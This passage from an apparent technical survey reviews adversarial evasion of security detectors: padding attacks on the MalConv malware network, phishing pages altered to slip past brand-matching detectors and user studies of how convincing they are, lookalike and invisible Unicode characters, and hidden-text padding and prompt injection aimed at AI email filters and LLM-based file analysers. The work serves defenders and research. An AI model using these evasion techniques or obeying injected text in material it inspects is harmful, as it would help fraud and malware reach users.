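Suciu and colleagues tried to reproduce this attack, but none of their altered files evaded detection. One difference was that their network used a special marker for the empty space after a file, while Kolosnjaji and colleagues had used zeros. Suciu and colleagues then tried a simpler white-box attack, which calculates all the added bytes in a single step, on three copies of MalConv trained on different data. They attacked 400 files that each copy had detected.

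| Training files | Random bytes | Bytes copied from harmless files | Calculated bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,598 | 0% | 9% | 1% |
| 900,000 (EMBER) | 0% | 2% | 33% |
| 12.5 million | 0% | 1% | 71% |

The figures are evasion rates with 10,000 added bytes. The copy with the most training data was the hardest to evade with harmless bytes and the easiest to evade with calculated ones, so which copy was most robust depended on the attack. Suciu and colleagues suggest that the larger collections taught the network more about sequences of bytes, which made a single calculation a better guide. An attack that recalculated after each change might have done better against the copy with the least training data.

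Filling the gaps between sections evaded the EMBER copy 15% of the time and the largest copy 28% of the time. Those rates are lower, but the method was more effective per changed byte. Against the largest copy, filling about 1,000 bytes in the gaps worked 27% of the time, compared with roughly 20% for adding the same number at the end.

How well an attack works also depends on the network's design. Demetrio and colleagues compared attacks on MalConv with attacks on a network that keeps track of where patterns occur. All the attacks worked well against MalConv, but only those that shifted the program's contents to make room for new bytes worked well against the other network. Changing about 2% of the input was enough to evade most of the models they tested, with either white-box or black-box access. They used 104 malicious programs and checked the types of change on a Windows machine, but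 did not run every altered file.

Lucas and colleagues attacked MalConv and two similar networks. For each network, they used 100 malicious files that were not packed and set the detection threshold for a false positive rate of 0.1%. Random changes to the code got at most four of the 100 files past any network, even with 200 variants of each file. When they used white-box calculations to guide the changes, the strongest attacks got nearly every file past the networks in at least one of ten attempts. Replacing and reordering instructions without moving any code worked on at most 52% of files. A black-box attack using only the network's scores succeeded on 95%, 92% and 59% of files.

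They also altered a separate set of 95 malicious programs and submitted them to 68 commercial scanners. The median number of scanners that detected a file was 55 before alteration, 43 after random changes, and 33 to 36 after changes guided by the research networks. One popular product missed 85% of the files from one version of the attack. About half of the scanners still detected a typical altered file, although the changes had fooled the research networks. Packing the original files instead raised the median to 59.

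### Much lower rates in 2026

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, November 2026) repeated several of the published attacks using 1,000 malicious files that a newly trained MalConv had detected.

| Change to the file | Evasion rate |
|---|---|
| 1, 10 or 100 KB of random bytes | 0% |
| Bytes from harmless files | 0–1% |
| Altered DOS header | 0.1% |
| 1 KB of white-box padding | 2.6% |
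| 10 KB of white-box padding | 16.8% |

The white-box padding used Kolosnjaji and colleagues' method, with the same 20 rounds and about the same number of bytes. That method has produced evasion rates of 60%, 0% and 16.8% against three versions of the same network design.

The header result also differs from earlier work. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) reports that Demetrio and colleagues found that MalConv relied on header bytes and largely ignored the rest of the file. In Canale's network, the DOS header accounted for only 0.8% of the influence on the score and the body of the file for 86%, which Canale gives as the reason the header attack failed. However, the first four kilobytes of a file were enough to classify it about as well as the whole file, so these shares do not show how well the network could perform without the body.

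Training data probably explains much of the difference between the studies. Canale's malware came from a large public collection, and the harmless files came from a limited range of open-source software. The two groups were so different that simply counting byte values was enough to rank a random malicious file above a random harmless one 99% of the time. A network trained on such data may score malware so far above the threshold that adding a few thousand bytes cannot bring the score below it.

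If so, the low evasion rates don't show that the detector is good. When Canale tested the same network on harmless programs built with a set of tools missing from its training data, 18% of them received a malware score above 0.999. The network had partly learned to recognise how a program was built. A detector that gives high scores to a lot of unfamiliar software can be hard to evade, but it would raise too many false alarms to be useful.

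The attacker's effort also matters. Lucas and colleagues tested another group's padding attack on their own copy of MalConv and evaded it 98% of the time. They allowed up to 200 rounds and padding of up to 5% of the file's size, which for their largest files was more than twice Canale's 10 KB. Nobody has published a test of the same attack with the same limits on both networks, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from effort and how much from the training data.

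Results can also differ within a study, and the detector that catches more unaltered malware can catch less once the files are changed. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) tested several versions of MalConv on malware with up to 10,000 changed bytes. The share of malware detected fell from 94.2% to 85.0% for one version and from 97.8% to 73.8% for another.

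Across these studies, random bytes and random code changes rarely fool a byte-reading network, so an attacker needs some information about the target or a good substitute for it. A substitute with the same design is not always good enough. When Suciu and colleagues took files that evaded one copy of MalConv and tried them on another copy trained on different data, at most two of 400 evaded it. The code changes made by Lucas and colleagues transferred better, since they reduced detection by commercial scanners that had not been used to design them. A published evasion rate is therefore mainly a reason for defenders to test their own detector at the threshold they use.

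## Phishing pages that must pass the detector and still deceive the reader

A phishing page has to persuade its recipient, whereas an altered program only has to run. An alteration that gets the page past a detector is useless if it makes people suspicious, so researchers have begun to test such pages on people as well as on detectors.

### What a phishing detector examines

Browsers first check a page's address against a blocklist of known phishing addresses. A blocklist almost never blocks a genuine page, but it can't stop phishing pages that nobody has reported yet. Some security companies therefore add a trained detector, which judges pages by their address, code or appearance.

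A detector that analyses web addresses may use their length and the characters in them. One that analyses page code looks for features such as login forms, hidden buttons and links that lead nowhere. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), Yuan, Hao and colleagues trained a detector on 22 such features, using 30,000 pages, half of them phishing. It caught 98% of phishing pages and wrongly flagged 4% of genuine ones.

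Detectors that judge appearance look for a resemblance to a particular brand. Phishpedia and PhishIntention, two widely studied research systems, take a screenshot, find the logo in it, and compare it with a reference list of logos. A neural network turns each logo into a list of numbers. If v is the list for the logo on the page and r is the list for a reference logo, their similarity is

s(v, r) = (v · r) / (‖v‖ ‖r‖),

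which equals 1 when the two lists have the same proportions. If the highest similarity reaches a threshold, the detector treats the page as showing that brand's logo and checks whether the address belongs to the brand. A page that shows PayPal's logo at an address PayPal doesn't own counts as phishing.

If no reference logo is similar enough, the detector passes the page. Most websites belong to companies outside the reference list, so flagging every unmatched page would produce many false positives. Phishers can therefore evade the detector by making a page look less like the brand it imitates. PhishIntention also checks whether the page asks for login details. Another system, VisualPhishNet, compares whole screenshots instead of logos.

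### Two conditions at once

For each person who follows a link to the page, the phisher's chance of success is

P(the page passes the detector) × P(the page deceives the person, given that it passes).

A change that helps a phishing page pass the detector can make the page less likely to deceive the reader. If the detector reads only the page's code, the phisher can often avoid this trade-off, because many code changes don't show on the screen. The trade-off is much harder to avoid when the detector matches the page's appearance to known brands. An exact copy of PayPal's login page is the most convincing to a customer but also the easiest to match, so the phisher needs a page that customers still mistake for PayPal's and the detector fails to match.

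A security company can also use the second probability to decide which misses to fix first. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* that a missed page is only an annoyance if the user recognises and closes it, but a serious problem if the user believes it. Most technical papers report evasion rates, which cover only the first probability.

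### How people judged altered pages

Yuan and colleagues measured the second probability with two online surveys, each of 235 people in the United States. Every participant saw screenshots of 15 pages, one for each of 15 well-known brands, and rated each page on a six-point scale from "definitely phishing" to "definitely legitimate".

In both surveys, seven of the 15 pages were genuine. The other eight in the first survey were ordinary phishing pages. In the second survey, four were phishing pages that the researchers had altered and that had evaded their own code-reading detector, and four were real phishing pages that had evaded a security company's brand-matching detector. Participants could also explain each rating in their own words.

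| Type of phishing page | Recognised as phishing | Explanations that named the alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 51% | – |
| Typing errors added | 85% | 69 of 93 |
| Small images added at the foot | 53% | 8 of 61 |
| Password shown in plain text | 56% | 11 of 137 |
| Different background image | 50% | 3 of 89 |
| Real pages that had evaded the commercial detector | 63% | Not known |

Participants in the first survey did better than random guessing. They flagged 51% of the fake pages but only 14% of the genuine ones, whereas someone guessing at random would have flagged both equally often.

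Typing errors were by far the easiest alteration to recognise. Replacing the background changed much more of the picture, but people recognised those pages no more often than unaltered ones. The amount of visible change is therefore a poor predictor of how suspicious a page looks.

A phisher might still choose typing errors if nothing else worked. An unaltered page has a 2% chance of passing the code-reading detector and a 49% chance of going unrecognised as phishing, so its chance of doing both is about 1% if the pages that pass are as convincing as the rest. A misspelt page that passes has a 15% chance of going unrecognised, so adding typing errors helps the phisher if more than about one misspelt page in 15 gets past the detector. A new background would be better still, since half of the participants failed to recognise those pages.

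### What the regression adds

Each participant rated 15 pages, and some people are better at this than others. Yuan and colleagues allowed for such differences with a regression. If p is the probability of a correct answer, their model has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b_page + b_brand + u,

where b_page depends on the type of page, b_brand on the participant's familiarity with the brand, and u on the participant's own tendency to answer correctly. Ordinary phishing pages are the baseline, so their b_page is 0.

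The odds of a correct answer were about 5.6 times as high for pages with typing errors (b_page = 1.723) and about 1.6 times as high for pages that had evaded the commercial detector (b_page = 0.484). Chance alone would produce differences this large less than once in 1,000 times.

The other three alterations had no statistically significant effect, which doesn't prove they had none. For the new background, the estimate was −0.075 with a standard error of 0.144, which is compatible with recognition rates from roughly 42% to 56%. The background could have made the pages somewhat more convincing or slightly less convincing.

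Participants also made more mistakes about brands whose websites they visited often. Their odds of a correct answer were about 16% lower, which would turn a 50% chance into 46%. Yuan and colleagues suspect overconfidence is the cause. But the model uses a single term for visiting habits across genuine and fake pages, so it cannot show whether regular visitors trusted more fakes or doubted more genuine pages.

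### Recognising a page without noticing the alteration

The last column of the table counts only explanations specific enough to classify, which made up 37% of all answers in the second survey. Of the 89 explanations for pages with a new background, only three were about the background, and 43 were unrelated reasons for correctly calling the page phishing. One participant, for example, objected to the number of competing brands at the top of the page.

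People who trusted the altered pages often did so for reasons unrelated to the pages themselves. One participant said a fake Wells Fargo page was legitimate because they were a customer and had checked their account just before the survey.

The position of added images may also matter. Participants recognised 58% of pages with added images when the whole page fitted on the screen, but only 27% when the images were further down a long page. Only two brands had long pages, so those brands may explain the difference.

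Yuan and colleagues told participants at the start that the survey was about phishing. This priming probably made people more alert than usual, so the researchers treat their results as an upper limit on what users would recognise. The limit isn't strict, because the screenshots left out the page's address and participants couldn't click on anything. Earlier studies found that most people make poor use of addresses, but some participants would presumably have noticed a wrong one.

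### Participants who did not expect phishing

Draganovic and colleagues avoided priming by advertising their survey as a study of how people perceive website content. The 126 participants, most of them from Austria, Germany and Switzerland, saw screenshots of 18 real phishing pages and two genuine ones. They rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that each screenshot showed a webpage of a popular brand.

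The phishing pages came from a company whose brand-matching detector has two thresholds. It blocks pages that score above the upper threshold, passes those that score below the lower one, and queues the rest for analysts. All 18 pages scored between the thresholds. Analysts identified them as phishing, but the detector had not blocked them while they were in the queue.

The phishing pages received an average rating of about 4. The first page, a close copy of Instagram's login page, averaged about 4.8, while a Netflix page with the wrong logo and unfamiliar colours averaged about 3. Among the 103 German-speaking participants, whose answers Draganovic and colleagues examined more closely, only eight rated the Instagram page 3 or lower, while 61 rated the Netflix page that low. The same detector had failed to block both pages, but the Instagram copy was much more dangerous.

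Technical knowledge made little difference to how people rated the best copies. People with a strong interest in IT gave the first four pages an average rating of 4.46, and people who used IT only for entertainment or when necessary gave them 4.56, a gap that could easily be due to chance. On the last ten pages, the averages were 3.65 and 4.10. People who knew a brand rated its fake pages slightly higher than people who didn't (4.14 against 3.96), which fits the overconfidence that Yuan and colleagues suspected.

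These ratings are harder to interpret than a recognition rate. Someone might agree that a screenshot shows a Netflix page and still hesitate to enter a password there. Draganovic and colleagues showed the pages in a fixed order, with the most convincing first. The experts' lower ratings near the end may therefore reflect cruder pages, growing suspicion, or both.

The survey also included no ordinary phishing pages that the detector had blocked, so it can't show whether evasive pages are more or less convincing than blocked ones. Yuan and colleagues made that comparison and found that people recognised the evasive pages as phishing more often. But different people took their two surveys, and those who saw the evasive pages also saw a page full of typing errors, which may have made them more suspicious of the rest.

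### Whether real attackers compute gradients

The real evasive pages in these surveys don't resemble the output of a gradient-based attack. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson et al., 2023) argues that this is typical, because attackers have easier methods that work.

They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, and found no incident involving adversarial examples. They then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages, most of which were unlike anything in its training data.

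Two researchers inspected 100 of the other pages and tried to infer how each had evaded the detector. The table shows the tactics they identified, and a page could use more than one. Yuan and colleagues drew their real evasive pages from the same collection.

| Tactic | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurry logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
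| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Multiple forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

A phisher can do any of these things without knowing how the model works. Apruzzese and colleagues say attackers prefer such methods because they cost less. Attackers face a whole system, and the model is only one part of it. Facebook's spam detector, for example, has several layers, some of which use no machine learning, and it responds with a delay, so a spammer may not learn which action led to detection.

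Attackers can also use expertise instead of computation. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team needed only 320 queries but was the last to submit a solution, while the third-place team used 608 queries and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing pages. Most research measures an attacker's effort by counting queries, which leaves out the time people spend.

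The evidence is weaker because the company took its pages from a queue of those the detector was unsure about. A skilled attacker would try to push the score well below the threshold, as Biggio and colleagues recommended in 2013, and the detector would then pass the page without queuing it. People who inspect screenshots would also miss a change too small to see. Conversely, a blurry logo may come from careless copying rather than deliberate evasion. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may be computing gradients even if no one can prove it.

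Even if they are right about attackers, it doesn't follow that detectors are robust. A phisher who can evade a detector by blurring a logo has no reason to try anything harder, so the absence of harder attacks is no evidence that the detector would withstand them.

An attacker can also search by trial and error instead of using gradients, as *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out.

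The argument is more useful for deciding what to defend against first. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies it to network monitors, whose gradients outsiders can't obtain and whose outputs they can't normally see. It concludes that most defences against gradient-based attacks take too many resources there for what they achieve. Defenders would have to revisit that conclusion if sophisticated attacks came to need fewer resources than they do today.

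### Brand matching on 451,514 phishing pages

A much larger test showed how often brand-matching detectors miss real phishing pages. For *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 451,514 phishing pages that imitated 270 brands between 2021 and 2023. They gave the detectors the same brand information to make the comparison fair, and also tested the detectors on 2,500 snapshots of genuine websites.

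| Detector | Phishing caught, familiar brands | Phishing caught, all brands | Genuine pages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhishIntention | 66.2% | 52.7% | 0% |
| Phishpedia | 88.0% | 70.5% | 16.2% |
| Involution | 84.8% | 66.7% | 4.0% |
| PhishZoo | 86.4% | 86.3% | 93.9% |
| VisualPhishNet | 40.6% | 41.3% | 13.5% |
| EMD | 31.3% | 30.3% | 26.4% |

PhishZoo flags nearly every page, so its detection rate is uninformative. Among the others, the logo-based detectors did best on brands they covered, but their detection rates fell by 14 to 18 percentage points when the test included brands they didn't cover. A seventh detector, DynaPhish, flagged no genuine pages but caught only 22% of a smaller sample of phishing pages.

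Phishpedia missed many phishing pages because its reference list lacked newer logos. Adding them raised its detection rate on familiar brands from 74.5% to 88.0%. A phisher who copied a company's new logo could have evaded the detector before this update without intending to.

### What 6,000 failures had in common

Ji and colleagues then inspected 6,000 missed pages by hand, 1,000 for each of six detectors. For the four detectors that use logos, they separated pages with a visible alteration from pages whose logo looked much like the real one.

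| Detector | Visible alteration | Logo similar to the real one |
|---|---|---|
| PhishIntention | 55.5% | 44.5% |
| Phishpedia | 73.6% | 26.4% |
| PhishZoo | 35.1% | 64.9% |
| Involution | 76.0% | 24.0% |

The most common visible difference was an outdated logo, which appeared on 458 of these 4,000 pages. Another 217 had no logo at all.

The logo comparison did not cause every miss on pages where the logo looked right. PhishIntention found the correct logo area on 377 of its missed pages, but only 28 of these passed its other checks, which include the search for a login form. A phisher can ask for information in ways that this search doesn't cover, such as through a QR code. The same checks help explain why PhishIntention flagged no genuine pages, but they also caused it to miss convincing fakes.

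Ji and colleagues also noticed that 190 of 206 missed logos scored between 0.6 and Phishpedia's threshold of 0.83. They suggest that some phishers may be adjusting logos to stay just under the threshold. But every missed logo scores below the threshold by definition, and a good copy would score fairly close to it even without deliberate adjustment. An unusual cluster just under the threshold, with a gap just above it, would be better evidence that phishers are adjusting their logos.

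In a further experiment, the researchers made their own alterations to the logos of 110 brands and paired the pages with imitation addresses. Phishpedia flagged 67.7% of pages with the original logo, but 17.9% after colour changes and 11.4% after the logo was removed. Subtle, calculated perturbations were less effective, and Phishpedia still flagged 52.7% to 62.1% of those pages.

This supports the claim that phishers don't need gradients, but the comparison favours the simple changes because Ji and colleagues calculated the perturbations against one model and tested them on others. Perturbations aimed directly at Phishpedia might have worked better.

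### A logo that appears late

A detector and a person may also see the same page at different moments. In *I can't recognize (yet)* (2026), Yuan, Rado and colleagues tested phishing pages whose images appeared gradually. The detector took its screenshot before the page was complete, while a recipient would see the finished page.

One experiment used 24 phishing pages that PhishIntention had caught in their original form. When a quarter or less of the logo was visible in the screenshot, all 24 pages evaded both PhishIntention and Phishpedia. About 70% evaded PhishLLM, a newer system that uses a language model to identify the brand. Hiding the logo did not help against VisualPhishNet, but that detector had already missed more than a third of the unaltered pages.

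Most phishers would not have needed this attack, because PhishIntention caught only 125 of the 991 recent, unaltered phishing pages the researchers collected. The rest imitated brands outside its reference list or were too recent for it.

Yuan, Rado and colleagues also showed 247 people videos of loading pages. In the first part, they didn't mention phishing and asked participants to compare a normally loading page with a slower version. Participants rated 73% of the pairs as similar or identical, and noticed longer delays more often.

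The researchers then warned participants that phishing pages may tamper with loading, and asked how far they would trust the page in each of 25 videos. In 72% of the answers, participants trusted the page at least somewhat. In the question, the researchers described each page as belonging to a well-known website, which invited participants to assume that it was genuine, so the 72% doesn't measure how many people the attack deceived. The answers mainly show that slow loading doesn't alarm most people, even after a warning.

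### Which misses deceive both

Attentive people would catch many of the cruder pages that detectors miss. Participants in the primed survey recognized most pages as phishing by their typing errors, and the Netflix page with the wrong logo raised doubts even among people who were not expecting phishing.

Close copies are more dangerous. The Instagram page deceived nearly everyone who saw it, and half of the primed participants failed to recognise pages with a new background as phishing. But these altered pages had evaded only a detector that analyses code, and one that matches brands might have caught them. Yuan, Rado and colleagues cite evidence that detectors that analyse appearance withstand alterations designed to evade code-based detectors.

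Ji and colleagues did not test their pages on users, so for many of the failures they found, it is hard to tell whether the page would still deceive a reader. A "visible" alteration is one that a researcher found while looking for it. A customer may not remember which version of a logo is current, and may not notice that a logo is missing.

The explanations that Yuan and colleagues collected suggest that altering a phishing page's logo is more likely to deceive both the detector and the reader than misspelling its text. Of 737 explanations for rating a page as phishing, 38% mentioned its text, 23% its layout and 23% what it asked the user to do. Only 9% mentioned images, whereas logo-based detectors depend heavily on one image, the logo. Misspelling the text alerts people and leaves the logo as easy to match as before.

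Recipients catch some phishing emails that filters miss. *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails* (Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, 2025) examines ten months of phishing messages that passed every security layer at five companies and that recipients then reported. The sample excludes messages that nobody recognised as phishing, so it can't be used to measure how often recipients are deceived.

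One alert recipient can protect others by reporting a phishing page, but the report often comes too late for some of them. If ten people open the same page and each independently has an even chance of recognising it, at least one almost certainly will, but the page will still deceive five on average.

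## Text that people and software read differently

A computer stores a message as a series of numbers. A display program turns the numbers into shapes on a screen, and a detector turns them into the units its model scores. Because the two programs work separately, an attacker can change what the detector receives without changing what the recipient sees. The attacker can also arrange a message so that the recipient understands something the detector misses.

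### From stored characters to tokens and shapes

Most software stores text in Unicode, a standard that gives every character its own number, or code point. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), who studied how attackers could exploit the standard in *Bad Characters*, put the total at 143,859 characters. Some of them look alike. The Latin letter "a" and a Cyrillic letter used in Russian have different code points, but most fonts draw them identically. Here is the word "cocoa", followed by a copy whose last letter is Cyrillic:

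| | 1st letter | 2nd letter | 3rd letter | 4th letter | 5th letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary word | 99 | 111 | 99 | 111 | 97 |
| Copy | 99 | 111 | 99 | 111 | 1072 |

Software displays the two words by looking up each code point in a font, which supplies a shape called a glyph. The words end in different code points, but the glyphs for those code points usually match, so a reader sees "cocoa" twice. A program that searches for "cocoa" finds only the first word.

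Language models usually process text as tokens, which are common words or pieces of words, rather than as single letters. A tokeniser splits the text, and the model looks up a list of numbers it has learned for each token. The tokeniser might have a single token for "cocoa" but split a version ending in a Cyrillic "a" into "coco" and the Cyrillic letter, a combination the model has rarely or never seen in training. Some older systems replace anything unfamiliar with a single "unknown" placeholder. When Boucher and colleagues put a Cyrillic "a" into "paypal" and had Google Translate translate it into Russian, it returned the word for "father".

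### Where the two readings part

Lookalike and invisible characters change the tokens but leave the text looking almost the same. One invisible character, the zero-width non-joiner, keeps two neighbouring letters from joining, which matters in scripts such as Arabic. Inside an English word it changes nothing on the screen, but it can break the word into unfamiliar tokens. Other invisible characters control the direction of the text, so the letters can be stored in a different order from the one displayed.

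Emails and web pages can also hide text, because they carry styling instructions as well as words. A sender can make ordinary words too small to see or give them the colour of the background. Cisco Talos, a security research group, explains that the victim never sees such text, but the software that parses the email still reads it.

Unlike hidden text, which reaches only the software, layout can carry a message that only a person can piece together. People notice which words are highlighted and can read down a column as well as along a line, but a tokeniser usually loses most of this information.

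### Lookalike and invisible characters

Scammers used lookalike characters against people before anyone used them against models. In July 2000, according to Boucher and colleagues, a fake PayPal site used a capital "I" in place of the final "l" of "PayPal" in its address. By late 2018, according to *Fall of Giants* (2021), attackers were putting invisible characters into phishing links to get past Microsoft's email filters. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) then reported that swapping letters for lookalikes sharply reduced the accuracy of language models but affected people mildly or not at all. Models at the time had no built-in information about which characters look alike.

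Boucher and colleagues extended this to eight models, using black-box attacks with at most five alterations per sentence. On 250 abusive sentences, lookalike, reordering and deletion characters cut the performance of an IBM toxicity detector by up to 75%. Invisible characters had no effect on it, probably because its tokeniser discards them. An alteration's success can therefore depend on a routine step before the model.

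Text-message filters were still vulnerable in 2026. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, first sent altered messages between real phones to see which alterations survived delivery. Invisible and lookalike characters arrived intact, but characters that control text direction did not. The table shows how much spam three filtering apps then caught.

| App | Unaltered spam | Visible space inside keywords | Invisible characters | Lookalikes |
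|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mezo | 89.6% | 47.3% | 42.6% | 41.2% |
| SMS Shield | 78.5% | 51.4% | 45.2% | 42.7% |
| VeroSMS | 79.3% | 54.8% | 46.3% | 40.4% |

A visible space weakened these filters nearly as much as an invisible character did, so the main benefit of using an invisible character against them is that the recipient sees a clean message.

Alterations can also make spam easier to detect. Inserting a letter into the spam's keywords raised one publicly available model's detection rate from 78.3% to 89.0%. The researchers' own best model caught 94.9% of messages with invisible characters but only 41.3% of those with lookalike characters. Retraining it on inserted letters and invisible characters raised the rate for lookalikes to 79.7%, compared with 99.5% when the training also covered lookalikes.

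Attackers have used invisible characters on a much larger scale in email. Microsoft's *ASCII smuggling* (2026) describes a search for hidden instructions to AI assistants. The search instead found fake business-loan offers in which the senders had split words such as "funding" with an invisible character. About 21,000 messages matched the search on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day, and high volumes continued on weekdays until mid-May.

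Microsoft says that protections that did not depend on spotting the characters, such as checks on the sender and the links, flagged over 99% of the messages. This is good evidence that the trick achieved little against the whole system, but it does not show how a text classifier would have done alone. The characters also exposed the senders, because ordinary email hardly ever contains them.

### Phishing emails padded with hidden text

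Adding harmless words to a scam can get it past a filter, as with the toy spam filter at the start. If the scammer hides those words with page styling, a filter that reads the source still counts them, but the recipient sees only the scam.

Attackers now try this on newer detectors. Bertiger and Wescott's *Prompt injection attacks don't look like what you're seeing in social media* (May 2026) describes two examples caught by their employer, Sublime Security. A fake cloud-storage notice contained invisible text from a real Adidas newsletter. A health-insurance lure contained a passage from a romance novel, in almost the same colour as its background. The attackers presumably hoped the detector would take the first email for a newsletter and the second for a story.

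The hidden text contained no instructions, so although Bertiger and Wescott call this a form of prompt injection, it is closer to the added "good words" that Lowd and Meek studied in 2005.

Their answer to whether hidden text works is "It depends." They think enough of it could sway a verdict if the other signs of fraud were weak. The signs in the cloud-storage email were strong, and included a suspicious link, urgent wording and a first-time sender. Wescott told the trade publication IT Brew, "We did not see it work", but could imagine a situation in which it would. Wescott had seen a few dozen distinct cases in the week of the interview.

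That statement deserves some weight, but a security company can't easily tell when its own detector has failed. If hidden text caused the detector to let a malicious email through and nobody reported the email, the company might never find out.

The tactic is common. *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) reported that almost all the prompt injection Sublime was seeing was meant to obtain a harmless verdict. In July, Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) reported more than a million phishing emails with hidden text since April. According to eSecurity Planet's *Million Email Phishing Campaign Uses Text Salting*, the senders used words such as "puppy" and "book" to dilute "reward" and "gift card". But Barracuda counted emails it had detected, so its total measures how often attackers try the method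 rather than how often it succeeds.

### Messages that only a person can piece together

The experimental evidence is stronger for layout. In a study that appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, Yang and colleagues embedded abuse in harmless online reviews and ran two rounds of tests to find out which arrangements people could still read.

In the first round, 120 people compared pairs of passages that contained the same abuse in different arrangements, and said which made it easier to recognise. This reduced 108 arrangements to 21. In the second, 250 people looked for harmful content in single passages and typed out what they found. Some claimed to recognise everything but had typed only a word or two. After the researchers corrected for this, recognition averaged 80% across the 21 arrangements and ranged from 72% to 92%. They kept ten for the attack.

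Because participants knew they might see abuse, they probably looked harder than someone scrolling through reviews. But in separate surveys that contained only harmless passages, people reported abuse about 3% of the time, so participants were not simply answering yes.

The study's main figures, over 86% recognition and under 1% detection, are for an attacker who can submit up to three versions and needs only one to pass. Some systems did better against a single version. Microsoft's Azure detector caught 12–17% of passages in the most readable arrangement, depending on the type of abuse, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite caught 7–12%. Eight other systems caught less than 6%. These rates are still very low compared with the 61–89% of original phrases that Azure had caught.

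Simply mixing the abuse into harmless text got about 70% of passages past Google's Perspective detector, and the best arrangement with highlighting got 99% past it. Much of the evasion therefore seems to come from dilution, as in padded spam, rather than from layout. Highlighting cannot change the score of a detector that discards it, so the formatting codes or the new word order probably altered the input as well.

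Simpler changes did much worse against the larger models. Three older attacks that misspell or replace words got past GPT-4o no more than 10% of the time.

### Cleaning up the characters

Microsoft advises converting text to a standard form before a detector scores it ("normalize before you match"). Removing the invisible character, for example, turns the split word back into "funding". This takes little work and needs no change to the model.

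Lookalike characters are harder to handle. Unicode normalisation merges different ways of storing the same character, such as "é" as one code point or as "e" plus an accent, but it keeps Latin and Cyrillic letters distinct, so the defender needs a separate table of lookalikes. The Unicode Consortium publishes lists of them, but Boucher and colleagues call a complete mapping a daunting task.

Removing or converting these characters would mainly harm people who write in non-Latin scripts. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) notes that direction controls support languages written from right to left, and that the non-joining character keeps apart letters that would otherwise connect. Persian uses that character in ordinary spelling. Converting every Cyrillic "a" to a Latin one would garble Russian. A defender could convert letters only in words that mix alphabets, but that rule would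 miss "cocoa" written entirely in Cyrillic lookalikes.

Even a search for invisible characters that almost nobody uses can catch harmless emails. Microsoft's first version kept flagging emails that contained the English, Scottish or Welsh flag emoji, because those emojis include the same characters.

Defenders can limit the damage by cleaning only the detector's copy of a message and delivering the original, so that cleaning doesn't introduce misspellings into the text the recipient reads. The detector may still misjudge messages in some languages.

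Cleaning does not remove hidden padding, because the padding consists of ordinary characters. It also works poorly against rearranged abuse. Yang and colleagues point out that if a platform strips colour and other formatting, an attacker can use capital letters instead, which about 80% of people could still follow.

### Reading the message as an image

A defender can instead display the message, take a picture of it, and use optical character recognition (OCR) to read the text from the image. The detector then gets roughly what the recipient sees. Displaying the message removes both invisible characters and hidden padding, and OCR reads most lookalikes as the letters they resemble. Microsoft's email filter can do this.

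Boucher and colleagues tested OCR as a defense on an English-to-French translation model, with 500 altered sentences for each type of attack. OCR stopped every attack based on invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most of those based on lookalike characters. It also lowered the quality score for translations of unaltered sentences by 6.2%, because it sometimes misreads ordinary text.

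The test used English sentences in a single font, and the researchers had trained the OCR software on that font. The loss could be larger for real emails with varied designs, and for scripts that the software reads less well. Rendering each message as an image and running OCR on it also takes more computing than reading its text directly.

*Invisible Threats* (2023) describes how an attacker could tamper with the OCR software itself so that it adds invisible characters to its output. This requires access to the software, which an ordinary phisher is unlikely to have.

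OCR helps little with layout because it normally returns words line by line, without their emphasis, which is close to what the detector already had. A model that judges the image directly might notice the highlighted words. Yang and colleagues conclude that effective defence currently requires access to the model's internals, but they tested systems that judge text, so their results don't rule out using a model that judges images.

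### Comparing the two readings

Instead of replacing the source text with the OCR text, a defender can keep both and look for differences. If the source contains N words and V of them are visible, the hidden share is

(N − V) / N.

If a scammer adds 240 hidden words to a 60-word email to make it look harmless, 80% of the email's words are hidden, which is a reason to suspect it.

Many legitimate newsletters hide a line of preview text for the inbox, or a second layout for phones, so a difference between what people and software read does not prove fraud. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle* examines how common concealed content is in legitimate email as well as in spam. The defender has to set a threshold for how much hidden content is suspicious, and an attacker who hides only a few words may stay below it.

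OCR software reads some languages badly. If it misses three words in ten, a message with no hidden text has an apparent hidden share of 0.3. A single threshold for all languages would then produce more false positives for some groups of writers than for others, so the defender would need to measure the OCR error rate in each language before setting a threshold.

The comparison also fails on rearranged abuse because every word is visible. The source and the picture contain the same words, so the hidden share is zero.

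## Language models that take instructions from the material they inspect

Security companies now use language models to examine suspicious files. A model can read a script, or a summary of a program, and explain in plain English what the code appears to do. Some attackers have responded with prompt injection, which means placing text in material that a language model will read, in the hope that the model will follow it as an instruction.

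### How a file reaches the model

A short script can be sent to the model whole, but a compiled program is usually too long to send as raw bytes, so other software first extracts evidence from it. *MARS* (Choi, 2026) describes one such system, which collects the file's headers, the functions it imports, the readable text inside it, any web addresses and signs of packing. It can also add decompiled code, an approximate reconstruction of the program's source. The system then sends this evidence to the model and asks it to classify the file as benign, suspicious, malicious or unknown.

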